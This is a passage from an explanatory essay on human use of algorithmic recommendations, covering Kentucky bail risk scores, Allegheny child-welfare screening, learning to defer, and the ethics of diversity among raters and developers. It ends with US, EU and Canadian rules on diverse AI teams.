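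A new charge while another case was pending added seven points. Earlier misdemeanour convictions, a history of drug or alcohol abuse and the lack of a verified local address each added two. A defendant with all four scored 13, and a prior felony conviction would have raised the score to 14. Judges heard only the risk level, which was low for 0 to 5 points, moderate for 6 to 13 and high for 14 to 24.

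Kentucky's House Bill 463 took effect on 8 June 2011. It required officers to tell judges each defendant's risk level, which had previously been optional. The legislature recommended release without money bail, which Albright calls "lenient bail", for defendants at low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation for those at high risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". Kentucky was among the first states to require judges to use a risk assessment before trial, according to The Intercept (2020), and similar tools have since spread across the country.

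Legislators chose the cut-off for recommending lenient bail, and they could have set a much stricter one using the same scores. About 90% of cases had low or moderate scores, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32% of cases. To match that rate, the legislature would have had to recommend lenient bail only for scores below 4.

### Separating the recommendation from the prediction

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared about 142,000 cases from before and after the law, using a method called difference-in-differences:

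effect = (change in lenient bail for low and moderate scores) − (change for high scores).

High-scoring defendants got no recommendation, so the change in their cases shows what else was happening in the courts. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the law. Lenient bail for low and moderate scores rose by 16 percentage points from 31%, which implies that judges still overrode the recommendation in roughly half of the cases it covered.

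The law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. This could have changed which defendants came before a judge, so Albright left those offences out. Before the law made the risk levels compulsory, some judges may not have heard them, so part of the increase could come from the prediction and not the recommendation.

A revised version of the paper, Albright (2025), deals with this by comparing defendants who scored 13, just below the cut-off, with those who scored 14. The two groups are similar, but only those who scored 13 got the recommendation. After the law, they were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those who scored 14. Before the law, they were already 6.5 points more likely to get it, because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high" and fewer of them had felony convictions. The gap therefore grew by 6.2 points,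 which is about 40% of the 16% rate for defendants who scored 14.

The recommendation was the same on both sides of the boundary between low and moderate, so a change at that boundary after the law would show how many judges had previously ignored the levels. The "low" label made a difference of 9.9 points after the law and about 7.9 before it, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other 20%, Albright estimates the effect of the recommendation at 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off.

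Most judges already knew the predictions, so new information can't explain most of the increase. Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges, who are elected in Kentucky, from blame if a released defendant committed a crime. The results fit this explanation, but they would also fit if some judges simply did what the legislature asked.

More lenient bail doesn't necessarily lead to more releases, since some defendants would otherwise have paid bail and been released. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that the reform did not increase the number of releases.

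### Where the racial gap came from

Before the law, judges granted lenient bail to white and Black defendants at almost the same rate, 31% and 30%. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Albright directly estimated the difference between these increases at 8.0 points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 15, so its direction is clearer than its size.

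After the law, Black defendants as a whole were 9.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail. If judges had always followed the recommendation and given money bail to everyone else, the gap would have been 3.3 points. This gap comes from the scores, which averaged 6.4 for Black defendants and 5.3 for white defendants, partly because more Black defendants had felony convictions or had missed court dates. By this comparison, the scores account for about a third of the gap and judges' discretion for two thirds. The split is rough, because a rule that grants lenient bail to 90% of defendants limits how large the gap can be.

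A statewide gap can arise even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike, so the gap does not by itself show that individual judges overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants. Suppose two counties have 1,000 defendants each, and judges in the first respond much more to the recommendation than judges in the second.

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Increase in lenient bail for both groups |
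|---|---|---|---|
| County 1 | 950 | 50 | 20 points |
| County 2 | 600 | 400 | 5 points |
| Average increase for white defendants | | | 14.2 points |
| Average increase for Black defendants | | | 6.7 points |

White defendants gain 7.5 points more on average, because most of them live where judges follow the recommendation.

Kentucky resembles this example. In more than half of its counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful more than 30% are. When Albright allowed each judge's response to the law to differ, the racial difference fell from 8.0 to 1.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. Albright reports this as a 75% fall, but it is 79% when calculated from the published estimates. The remaining difference is too uncertain to show that individual judges treated everyone alike, because its 95% interval includes a disadvantage of more than 8 points for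 Black defendants.

An earlier analysis, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019), does suggest that the same judges sometimes treated defendants of different races unequally. It used 383,080 decisions about male defendants by 563 judges, from 2009 to 2013. For low-risk defendants, differences between judges explained most of the growth in the racial gap. For moderate-risk defendants, a gap remained after accounting for those differences. One possible reason is that "moderate" covers a wide range of scores, so a judge who hears only the label may use race to guess where in that range a defendant falls.

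The 2025 version no longer mentions defendants' race in its abstract or introduction. It supports the earlier finding that recommendations change decisions, but doesn't retest the racial difference.

### Did the judges' own race or gender matter?

Albright also examined why some judges responded more than others. Among 114 judges with at least 50 decisions both before and after the law, those whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher responded about 4 points less to the recommendation. Albright suspects that judges in racially mixed counties expected less political protection from following it. But the relationship is not statistically significant after accounting for whether a county is rural, so some other difference between rural and urban courts may be responsible.

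Albright could also compare the race, gender and experience of 94 of these judges. None of these characteristics was significantly related to the judge's response after accounting for the share of Black defendants.

| Judge's characteristic | Difference in response to the recommendation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +5.7 points | −8 to +19 |
| Woman | −2.3 points | −7 to +3 |

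Female judges in Kentucky are unlikely to have differed much from male judges in how they used the recommendation, so appointing more women would probably not have changed how it was used. The result for Black judges provides almost no evidence either way, probably because there were few of them, so the effect of appointing more Black judges is unknown.

Bail decisions can vary with a judge's background even without an algorithm. In 22 US federal court districts between 2003 and 2013, Black judges were more likely than white judges to release white defendants without heavy conditions. Female judges were more likely than male judges to detain male defendants or require money from them. These differences don't show which judges were right.

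Taking the decision away from judges is one way to stop them from applying a recommendation unevenly. Kentucky has run a programme that automatically releases people arrested for low-level offences. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) found that the programme cut the total hours they spent in detention by 43%, but missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points. The effect on new arrests was small and not statistically significant. Such a rule treats everyone who qualifies the same way, but people with different past records may still qualify at different rates.

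### Experiments on the user's gender

Researchers can study the effect of users' identity more directly by giving many people the same cases. In *Do I Look Like a Criminal?*, Mallari, Inkpen and colleagues (2020) asked online workers to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Earlier work had found that stating a defendant's race in a text field made no significant difference. When Mallari and colleagues added photographs, women's predictions changed significantly but men's did not. Participants were also less likely to predict reoffending for Black defendants than for white ones.

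This is weaker evidence of a gender difference than it sounds. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the two effects are nearly the same size, so researchers need to test the difference between the effects directly. The experiment also concerned how a screen displays a case, not whether people follow an algorithm's advice.

Andi Peng, Besmira Nushi and colleagues studied hiring in *What You See Is What You Get?* (2019). Participants ranked candidates from a shortlist, like those hiring software often produces, and the researchers varied how many of the candidates were women. A balanced shortlist reduced gender bias for some professions but not for others, where participants' own preferences persisted. Participants' gender also affected their choices. Testing a balanced shortlist only on male recruiters might therefore give a different result from testing it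 on women.

*Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors* (van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues, 2021) found in an online study with 80 participants that gender and education influenced how fair people considered a model's predictions. The type of chart used to display the results also affected these judgments. The study measured perceptions, and people may still follow a model they consider unfair.

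In a later study by Yokota and Nakao, crowdworkers compared hypothetical hiring models, and their gender had no clear link with the measure of success they preferred.

### Call screeners in Allegheny County

In Kentucky, the racial gap was wider than it would have been if judges had always followed the recommendation. The opposite happened in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since 2016, workers there who answer calls about suspected child neglect or abuse have seen a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool uses public records to predict whether the county will later place the child in foster care, and the workers decide whether to send an investigator.

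Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues analysed four years of these decisions in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). If the county had relied on the score alone, the share of Black children it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. Under the workers' actual decisions, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, workers said they considered the whole situation and adjusted for things the tool couldn't take into account.

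| | Gap if staff had followed the algorithm | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky: Black defendants less likely to get lenient bail | 3.3 points | 9.3 points |
| Allegheny: Black children more likely to face an investigation | 20 points | 9 points |

County officials correctly called the research hypothetical, because workers could always override the tool and it had never been used without them. The 20-point figure also depends on the cut-off the researchers chose for their simulation. But any estimate of what staff contribute, including Kentucky's 3.3 points, requires a comparison with decisions that nobody made. The researchers repeated the analysis on an updated, differently processed dataset from the county and reached the same main conclusion, though some minor results changed.

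A smaller gap in investigation rates isn't necessarily better. If workers narrowed it by dismissing reports about children who were in danger, the change would have harmed those children. The effects on accuracy were less clear than the effect on the gap, partly because the tool predicts the county's own later decisions, which may be biased.

Separate evidence suggests that the workers could recognize bad scores. For a time, a technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers had other information about the family, so they could notice when a score did not fit it.

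The researchers compared the workers with the algorithm, not a diverse group of workers with a uniform one, so these findings don't show that a diverse staff narrowed the gap. Allegheny's screeners and Kentucky's judges also differed in training, information and pressure, any of which could explain why discretion had opposite effects.

### Sending each case to whoever judges it best

If users differ in predictable ways, a developer can build the system around those differences. *Predict Responsibly* (David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel, 2018) proposed learning to defer, in which a model handles some cases itself and passes others to a person. When several people are available, let *e*₀(*x*) be the model's expected error on case *x*, *e*ⱼ(*x*) the expected error of person *j*, and *c*ⱼ the cost of that person's time. The system passes the case to the person with the lowest *e*ⱼ(*x*)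 + *c*ⱼ if that sum is lower than *e*₀(*x*).

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applications, one model and two loan officers. Officer A used to work in a farming region and understands seasonal incomes, while officer B used to run a small business.

| Applicants | Number | Model's error rate | Officer A's error rate | Officer B's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 600 | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Seasonal | 200 | 30% | 10% | 25% |
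| Self-employed | 200 | 25% | 30% | 10% |

The model and officer A each make 140 errors alone, and officer B makes 130. If the officers' time costs nothing, the model and officer A together make 100 errors, because the model refers only the seasonal workers to A. The model and officer B together also make 100. With both officers, the system sends seasonal workers to A and the self-employed to B, and makes 70 errors. If the second officer had exactly A's strengths instead, the total would stay at 100.

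This differs from averaging the predictions of several developers' algorithms, because only one judgement counts in each case. It also doesn't use the officers' gender or ethnicity. The lender benefits from the officers' different knowledge, which it can measure by checking their past decisions.

If an officer's review counts as 0.17 of an error, the system should still refer seasonal workers' cases to the officer, who prevents 0.20 errors per case. It should decide self-employed workers' cases itself, because the officer would prevent only 0.15 errors per case.

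Estimating the error rates is the hard part. To distinguish an officer who is wrong 25% of the time from a model that is wrong 30% of the time, the lender needs more than 600 decisions of that kind from each. Refused applicants also leave no repayment record, just as defendants kept in jail have no chance to miss a court date. If the recorded outcomes are biased, the system will send cases to whichever officer or model shares the bias.

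Even so, choosing the right person may bring large gains. In one US bail system, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. They were more likely than the other judges to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to dramatic events. A court would benefit more from identifying these judges than from encouraging or forbidding overrides in general.

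Studies of deployment mostly compare individual users with each other or with an algorithm. Few test whether a more diverse group of users gets better results. To test this, a lender could randomly assign similar applications to diverse and uniform groups of officers with the same training and the same model, then compare errors and gaps between applicants. The lender would need many groups of each kind, since one diverse group might do well because of a single good officer.

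The lender would also have to decide whether officers work separately or discuss each case. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga note that diversity can make a group more reliable by encouraging criticism and delaying agreement, though the delay may conflict with a business's wish for speed. A judge who decides bail alone, in a few minutes on the phone, has no colleagues to discuss the case with. More diversity among Kentucky's judges could change which judge a defendant gets, but it could not produce such discussion unless the courts also changed how they decide bail.

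## Ethical and political reasons, and the rules on diversity

A court could have reason to want judges from different groups even if it found that they make no better bail decisions than judges from a single group. Defendants may have a claim to judges from the whole community, and good lawyers from every group may have a claim to a fair chance of becoming judges. These claims are about how people ought to treat each other, so measuring error rates can't settle them. Even people who accept these claims disagree about who should take part in decisions and how much power they should have.

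### Claims that don't depend on better results

In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young criticized theories that reduce justice to who gets what. She thought it also matters who makes the decisions, who gives orders at work and whose way of life is treated as normal. On this view, a lender could have equal error rates for every group and still treat its poorer applicants unjustly if only its managers decide what counts as an error. Customers don't normally vote on how a business works, because they can go elsewhere, so the argument is weaker for someone choosing between chatbots. It is stronger for a defendant or a welfare applicant, who has to accept whatever system the state uses.

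Young also wanted public bodies to give oppressed groups representation by helping their members organize, showing that they had considered each group's proposals, and letting each group veto policies that affect it directly. With such a veto, the benefit recipients who told Amsterdam to drop its welfare-check model could have stopped it themselves. But Young's list of oppressed groups in the United States was so long that most Americans belonged to at least one, and giving each group a veto could block many policies.

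Representing everyone affected also becomes harder as systems grow. Amsterdam could have held a vote among its welfare recipients, but a general-purpose chatbot affects people in almost every country, including many who never use it. Johannes Himmelreich objects in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023) that broad participation requires a lot of resources and partly duplicates what democratic institutions already do. This objection is serious where a legislature examines a system before anyone builds it, but weaker in a case like Amsterdam's, where the elected council heard about the model only when officials were ready to try it out.

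Another argument for diversity is based on past exclusion. Suppose a public panel discusses whether US courts should use software to predict reoffending. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga argue that Black, Latino and Indigenous communities may deserve more seats than their share of the population, because the justice system has harmed them disproportionately. This is the normic concept of diversity. The usual objection is that the person who gets the extra seat may not have suffered the wrong, while the person who loses it may have wronged nobody. This objection is serious when the seat is a well-paid job, but weaker for a temporary panel, where a seat is more a duty than a reward and the aim is to keep a harmed minority from being outvoted again.

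Legitimacy gives people a reason to accept a decision they think is wrong, as voters do when their party loses a fair election. A panel that includes the people a system affects might provide such a reason, or it might only make the system more popular. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga point out that involving a group that distrusts the government can lead its members to trust a tool more, and that this is good only if the tool is trustworthy. A survey that shows increased trust after a consultation is therefore not evidence that the decision became more legitimate.

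People who label data have a claim to fair pay and safe conditions regardless of who they are, and a company can violate that claim while its workforce becomes more diverse. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that Kenyan workers who labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for an OpenAI contractor took home less than $2 an hour. Hiring them made the group of people behind OpenAI's systems more diverse by nationality or ethnicity, but it gave the workers no influence over what the labels meant or how the company used them.

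Many companies prefer to defend diversity by its effect on performance, the so-called business case. This argument can persuade managers who don't care about justice, and researchers can test it. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga object that it treats a uniform team as normal, so that people from marginalized groups must earn their place by improving the results, which nobody asks of the majority. Relying on it is also risky because the average effect of team diversity on performance is close to zero, and a company with no other reason for diversity would have to give it up whenever the results were disappointing. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga add that the benefits are most likely to appear where people already value diversity for other reasons.

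### Standpoint theory

Some philosophers argue that justice and good results are linked. In *Whose Science? Whose Knowledge?* (1991), Sandra Harding argued that research should start from the lives of people at the margins of society, because those who benefit from an arrangement have little reason to examine it. For example, a welfare applicant has to learn how welfare officials think, including which answers make them suspicious, while an official can do the job for years without learning what it is like to receive an unannounced home visit. Harding called the result "strong objectivity" because researchers who start from the margins have to examine their own assumptions as well as their data.

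In this theory, people achieve a standpoint by engaging with an issue, for instance by comparing experiences with others and working out what causes them. Belonging to a marginalized group makes achieving one more likely but is not enough. Joy Buolamwini's work on face analysis fits this description, because she began with her own experience and then measured how often such software failed. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga explain that requiring people to engage with the issue guards against essentialism, the belief that everyone of the same gender or race thinks alike.

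Standpoint theorists also limit the claim to some contexts and treat it as testable. Someone who knows how a benefit office treats people, for example, has no advantage in judging a medicine's dose. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite studies from biomedical and social science that support the claim.

Helen Longino's *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) gives a different account of objectivity, one that privileges no group's view. For her, a community is objective to the extent that its members can criticize each other, which requires recognized venues for criticism, some shared standards, a real response to criticism and equality of intellectual authority. People who share an assumption are unlikely to notice it, so the community needs members who don't share it. A panel on welfare algorithms might start with benefit recipients if it followed Harding, but bring together recipients, officials,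 developers and others who will challenge one another if it followed Longino. This difference resembles Steel and colleagues' distinction between normic and egalitarian diversity.

Longino's conditions also show how a diverse group can fail. An organization that invites critics but never answers them meets the first condition and not the third.

Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), describes two ways of wronging people as knowers. In testimonial injustice, a listener believes someone less because of prejudice, as when a doctor discounts a patient's report of pain because of the patient's race. In hermeneutical injustice, people can't make sense of an experience, or make others understand it, because society lacks a concept for it. Fricker's example is sexual harassment before it had a name. A fixed list of labels can have a similar effect if it has no category for a harm that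 mostly affects people who didn't help write the list.

If Fricker is right, ignoring a person's knowledge can be unjust even when listening would not have changed the result. On her account, testimonial injustice requires prejudice, so a developer commits it by assuming that raters from poor countries can't judge difficult conversations, but not by removing a rater for giving every conversation the same label.

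Critics of diversity programmes object that they treat identity as a kind of opinion, although members of the same group often disagree. Young answered this objection in *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000) by distinguishing a person's social perspective from their interests and opinions. A perspective is the set of experiences and questions a person starts from. Two Black women may both know what it is like to be stopped by the police for no clear reason, while one wants more policing and the other less.

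This is a good defence of including people from different backgrounds, but it also implies two limits. If people with the same perspective can reach opposite conclusions, nobody can promise that a more diverse panel will move a decision in a particular direction, and nobody can infer a missing group's view from one of its members.

A harder problem for standpoint theory is deciding who has achieved a standpoint. Suppose a benefit recipient supports algorithmic screening. If a theorist can reply that she hasn't yet understood her situation, no evidence could count against the theory. To avoid this, researchers would need to judge people's engagement by something other than their conclusions, such as several years' work in a claimants' organization. They could then test whether recipients with that experience find more faults in a system than recipients without it, and more than outsiders who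 have studied the subject just as long. The experiments by Weidinger and colleagues and by Suvarna and colleagues sorted raters by group membership alone, so they tested a cruder claim than the one Harding and other standpoint theorists make.

### What raters are for

These arguments don't all support recruiting the same people. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, shows this for the raters whose preferences shape chatbots. Developers might want raters to apply the developers' judgement to more cases than the developers have time for (extension), supply information that the developers lack about facts or about what a community thinks (evidence), or make a decision that the developers then carry out (authority).

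| Role of the raters | Whom to choose | When raters disagree with developers | When raters disagree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developers would | Developers may overrule them | Treat it as noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Developers have reason to reconsider | Somebody is probably wrong |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Developers have reason to reconsider | Record how many hold each view |
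| Authority | A random, representative sample | Developers should comply | Settle it by a fair procedure, such as a vote |

Arguments from equal standing and legitimacy call for giving raters authority. Standpoint theory supports choosing raters as sources of evidence about facts, such as how a remark will harm the people it targets. Coyne argues that gathering this evidence requires a wide range of raters rather than a proportional sample, because a developer wants to learn about as many kinds of harm as possible. If raters only extend the developers' judgement, Coyne considers worries about diversity misplaced, and one would even expect the best raters to resemble the developers.

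Different questions about the same chatbot can therefore require input from different people. Coyne suggests using knowledgeable raters to check medication advice, and evidence of community standards to decide whether quoting an offensive song lyric is acceptable. A company may decide alone whether its chatbot sounds excited or neutral, since it owns the product and no other group has a strong moral claim to choose the tone. For political controversies, Coyne favours giving authority to a sample of the public.

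Adding raters gives better evidence about a fact only if each rater is more likely to be right than wrong. If most outsiders miss a coded insult, hiring more of them makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

But a random sample can leave out small groups entirely. If a minority makes up 2% of the population, a panel of 15 people drawn at random has a 74% chance of containing none of its members (0.98¹⁵), and a panel of 100 still has a 13% chance. A developer can reserve seats for the minority, but the panel is then no longer a simple random sample, and random selection was part of the case for its authority. Coyne accepts that small groups may deserve some influence even when they would ordinarily be too small to get a representative.

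Problems arise when developers mix the roles. For InstructGPT, an early chatbot-like model from 2022, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they tended to turn down raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Those two choices were consistent, because both treated raters as an extension of the researchers. It would have been incoherent to recruit a cross-section of the public, remove the people who disagreed with the researchers and then present the result as the public's choice. Coyne calls this danger "responsibility laundering", because a company could appear to share responsibility for its chatbot's behaviour while keeping control of it.

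Developers can also mix the roles by accident when their instructions are vague. If they ask for the more "harmless" answer without saying by whose standard, one rater may guess at company policy, another may consider what the neighbours would think, and a third may give a personal opinion. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why raters so often disagree. If so, some of the disagreement that researchers attribute to personal or demographic differences comes from the wording of the task.

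Coyne's classification of existing projects is less convincing than the distinction it is based on. Coyne counts jury learning, which predicts the votes of an imaginary jury, as an example of authority, which in Coyne's sense needs a random or representative group whose decision developers accept in advance. But in jury learning the developer chooses the jury's make-up, and a developer who keeps changing the jury until it gives acceptable verdicts is extending his or her own judgement.

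The requirement that developers bind themselves also excludes most public consultations. The Americans who helped write principles for an experimental Anthropic model could not make the company use them in its products. Te Hiku Media can decide what others do with Māori recordings, but its power comes from holding the data and setting the licence, and it is not a random sample of Māori.

There is also a good argument for leaving the decision with the company: if a panel of volunteers has the final word and the chatbot then harms someone, it may be unclear who is accountable. Coyne accepts that the extension model keeps responsibility with the developer, which may be desirable for that reason. But a company could set up a panel the way governments set up independent agencies, by making its decisions hard to overrule and writing down in advance who is accountable for what.

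### Where expertise conflicts with a right to decide

The philosopher David Estlund, whom Coyne draws on, argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule. Experts' greater knowledge is therefore not enough reason to deny ordinary people authority. A doctor can know exactly what an operation would do and still need the patient's consent. But being affected by a decision doesn't make someone an expert on it, and having the right to refuse a drug doesn't give a patient special knowledge of the safe dose.

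This suggests dividing the work. In the lending example, credit specialists can estimate how many good applicants a stricter model would reject, and applicants can help decide how many wrongful refusals are worth one avoided default. The division isn't always so clear. The developers of the US hospital algorithm probably thought using cost as the label was a technical choice, but it determined which patients counted as needy.

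Coyne's example of a political controversy is whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Coyne acknowledges that there is a correct answer, but assigns the decision to a representative body because a refusal affects democratic life. If that body voted for refusal, people who asked a simple factual question would get no answer. It seems better to let the public decide how a chatbot handles disputes about values, such as whether it should recommend a candidate, and to have the chatbot report election results according to the evidence.

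### Participation for show

An organization can also invite people without letting them change anything. Tokenism means including one or two members of a group mainly for appearances. Amoore (2023), in *Diversity in the Machine Learning Age*, quotes the feminist scholar Sara Ahmed's warning that "the sign of inclusion makes the signs of exclusion disappear". For example, a photograph of a mixed team can make it harder for a member to complain that nobody listens to her.

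In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss and colleagues make a similar criticism of AI projects, accusing them of "participation-washing". They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label images or solve the puzzles websites use to keep out bots already participate in machine learning through their work, often without recognition or pay. Consultation asks for people's views on a particular project and usually ends when the project does. Participation as justice needs a lasting relationship in which the people concerned share power. The three are easy to confuse, so a company can cite thousands of labellers or one workshop as evidence that it has involved the public.

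Consultation is a good way to get information, even when the people consulted have no share of the power. The testers in Singapore's red teaming challenge could not force a developer to change anything, but they found stereotypes that a foreign tester could easily have missed. Consultation becomes misleading when an organization presents it as consent. Young's proposal that public bodies must show how they considered a group's views is a useful minimum, because it lets outsiders check whether anyone responded.

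Measuring diversity doesn't prevent tokenism and may encourage it. Geldhauser and Diebel-Fischer examine a published score for the diversity of search results in *Is diverse and inclusive AI trapped in the gap*. To compute it, a programmer lists attributes such as gender and skin colour and sets an acceptable range for each. An attribute scores zero if its share of the results falls outside its range. The programmer combines the scores by taking their minimum, maximum or average.

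Suppose someone used this method on a panel of raters that scored 0.9 for gender, 0.8 for ethnicity and 0 for disability because it had no disabled members. Its overall score would be 0, 0.57 or 0.9, depending on how the scores were combined. An organization could honestly publish the 0.9. Geldhauser and Diebel-Fischer worry that such numbers hide the programmer's choices and end a debate that should continue. They also note that programmers may rely on stereotyped cues, such as treating high heels as a sign that a picture shows a woman. But if the score's ranges and components are published, readers can at least see that disabled people are missing, which they can't learn from a general promise of inclusion.

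Even sincere participation places a burden on the people involved. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga point out that in hate speech labelling, the people best placed to recognize abuse may also suffer most from reading it. The South Korean graduates who tested chatbots for prejudice against their own universities reported stress, although they also felt empowered. Exempting targeted groups to protect them leaves other people to decide what counts as abuse against them, but relying on those groups for every such label makes the victims responsible for dealing with the abuse.

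Developers can reduce the burden by telling raters what they will see, letting them stop without losing pay, limiting their hours and paying for support. They can also save insiders' time for difficult cases, since almost anyone can recognize an open threat. None of this justifies assigning abusive content to raters because of their identity, since a Muslim rater, for example, may have good reasons to prefer other work.

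### Is diversity an ideological goal?

Opponents of diversity rules in the United States argue that these rules make public bodies take sides. Which category is dominant, which groups count as marginalized and how much past exclusion matters are political questions on which citizens disagree. Some opponents also object to treating people differently by race or sex, whatever the purpose.

Opponents can also point to a clear failure by Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 produced pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms and of American founders who weren't white. Google apologized and temporarily stopped the tool from generating pictures of people. In the terms used by Steel and colleagues, Gemini had applied an egalitarian idea of diversity to a question about historical fact. An even mix of genders and ethnicities makes sense for a picture of "a surgeon", because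 the word implies neither, but a picture of the men who signed the Declaration of Independence should match the historical record.

The Gemini case is a good argument against distorting a system's answers, but it has little to do with who should build or test the system. Testers with varied political views might well have caught the problem. Leaving things as they are is not neutral either. A developer who trains a hospital algorithm on past costs favours some patients over others, even if nobody discusses the choice. The objection is stronger against fixed quotas and compulsory beliefs than against asking whether a team has overlooked somebody.

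### What the rules require

Governments in North America and Europe have adopted very different rules on diversity, and few of them bind private developers.

| Provision | What it asks for | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| US: NIST framework, Govern 3.1 (2023) | A diverse team informs decisions about AI risks | Nobody |
| US: AI Action Plan (2025) | NIST removes references to diversity from the framework | No private company |
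| US: order against "woke AI" (2025) | Federal agencies buy only language models that meet two principles | Agencies, and suppliers through their contracts |
| EU: AI Act, Article 95 (2024) | Authorities help to draw up voluntary codes, which can cover diverse teams | The authorities, but no company |
| EU: AI Act, Article 10 (2024) | Representative data for high-risk systems | Providers of those systems, once the duty applies |
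| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making (amended 2023) | An analysis of effects by gender and other identity factors | Federal departments |

### The United States

In January 2023, the US standards agency NIST published the *AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide for organizations that build or use AI. More than 240 organizations contributed to it over 18 months, according to the framework. Under its provision Govern 3.1, a diverse team should inform decisions about AI risks throughout the lifecycle. NIST's examples of diversity are "demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise, and backgrounds." NIST's *Audience* (2023) describes "demographically and disciplinarily diverse teams" as the ideal.

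NIST's reason is that a diverse team shares ideas and assumptions more openly, which creates chances to discover problems and risks. This is the information elaboration argument, and it doesn't rely on equal standing or past exclusion. The provision sets no numbers and doesn't specify which concept of diversity applies, so a company could satisfy it with a team of male engineers, lawyers and psychologists, or with a team of engineers from many ethnic groups.

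An employer that tried to follow the provision by reserving jobs for particular groups could break US law, which generally forbids hiring by race or sex. NIST warns in the framework's companion playbook that some methods of reducing bias use demographic data and may also conflict with bans on intentional discrimination. Advertising jobs more widely or asking outside groups to review a system carries less legal risk.

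In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework and remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. As of August 2026, NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) carried a notice that repeated this instruction and said a revised version was in progress. NIST's main page on the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, also describes version 1.0 as "being revised".

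The diverse-team provision therefore remained in the published text while NIST worked on its replacement. The revision may resemble the changes NIST made while drafting its digital identity guidelines. The first two drafts of those guidelines mentioned "equity" more than 30 times, but the final version of August 2025 dropped the word, according to Route Fifty's *NIST releases final digital identity guidelines after years of drafts* (2025). The previous guidelines, from 2017, had not used it either.

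Removing Govern 3.1 would have no direct legal effect, because the framework is voluntary and companies could still form diverse teams. It could matter indirectly, since a manager who wants a wider range of people on a project would lose an official document to cite.

President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* has more force than the plan and was signed on the day the plan appeared. Federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". "Truth-seeking" requires models to put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers to manipulate answers in favour of what the order calls dogmas, with diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example. Developers may still build in ideological judgements if users ask for them or can readily see them. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier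 broke the rules, the supplier must pay for removing the system.

The two principles can conflict. The order objects to including concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. But whether a particular institution disadvantages Black people is often a factual question, and the US hospital algorithm did disadvantage them. A model that avoided the subject to seem neutral would be less truthful. Supporters of the order can reply that it forbids manipulated answers and allows accurate ones, but someone still has to decide which answers are manipulated.

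The order applies to models' behaviour, not to the people who build them, so it doesn't forbid suppliers from employing varied raters or testers. A separate order of January 2025 does concern staff. It told agencies to require contractors to certify that they run no diversity programmes that violate anti-discrimination law. Lawful programmes are still allowed, but a company that is unsure whether its programmes are lawful may drop them to be safe.

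The White House budget office issued guidance on the two principles in December 2025, and agencies have since begun to write them into their purchasing. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, drafted a contract clause for AI. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had major objections to parts of a revised draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI. The agency issued the clause around the start of October as a deviation from the standard purchasing regulation. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, reports that some commenters on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

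Later that month, the Pentagon official in charge of contracting policy issued a memo with guidance for acquisition leaders on supporting both principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). In the United States, then, the rule in favour of diverse teams was always optional, while the newer rule against diversity as an ideology binds suppliers through their contracts.

### The European Union and Canada

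Article 95 of the EU's AI Act requires the EU's AI Office and the member states to facilitate voluntary codes of conduct. These can cover "inclusive and diverse development teams" and the participation of stakeholders in design, among other subjects. Companies can write a code themselves or with outside groups. A code should have clear objectives and indicators of progress, so a company that signs one has to decide what it means by a diverse team. The article doesn't specify a measure, so the company could count job titles, nationalities or the share of women.

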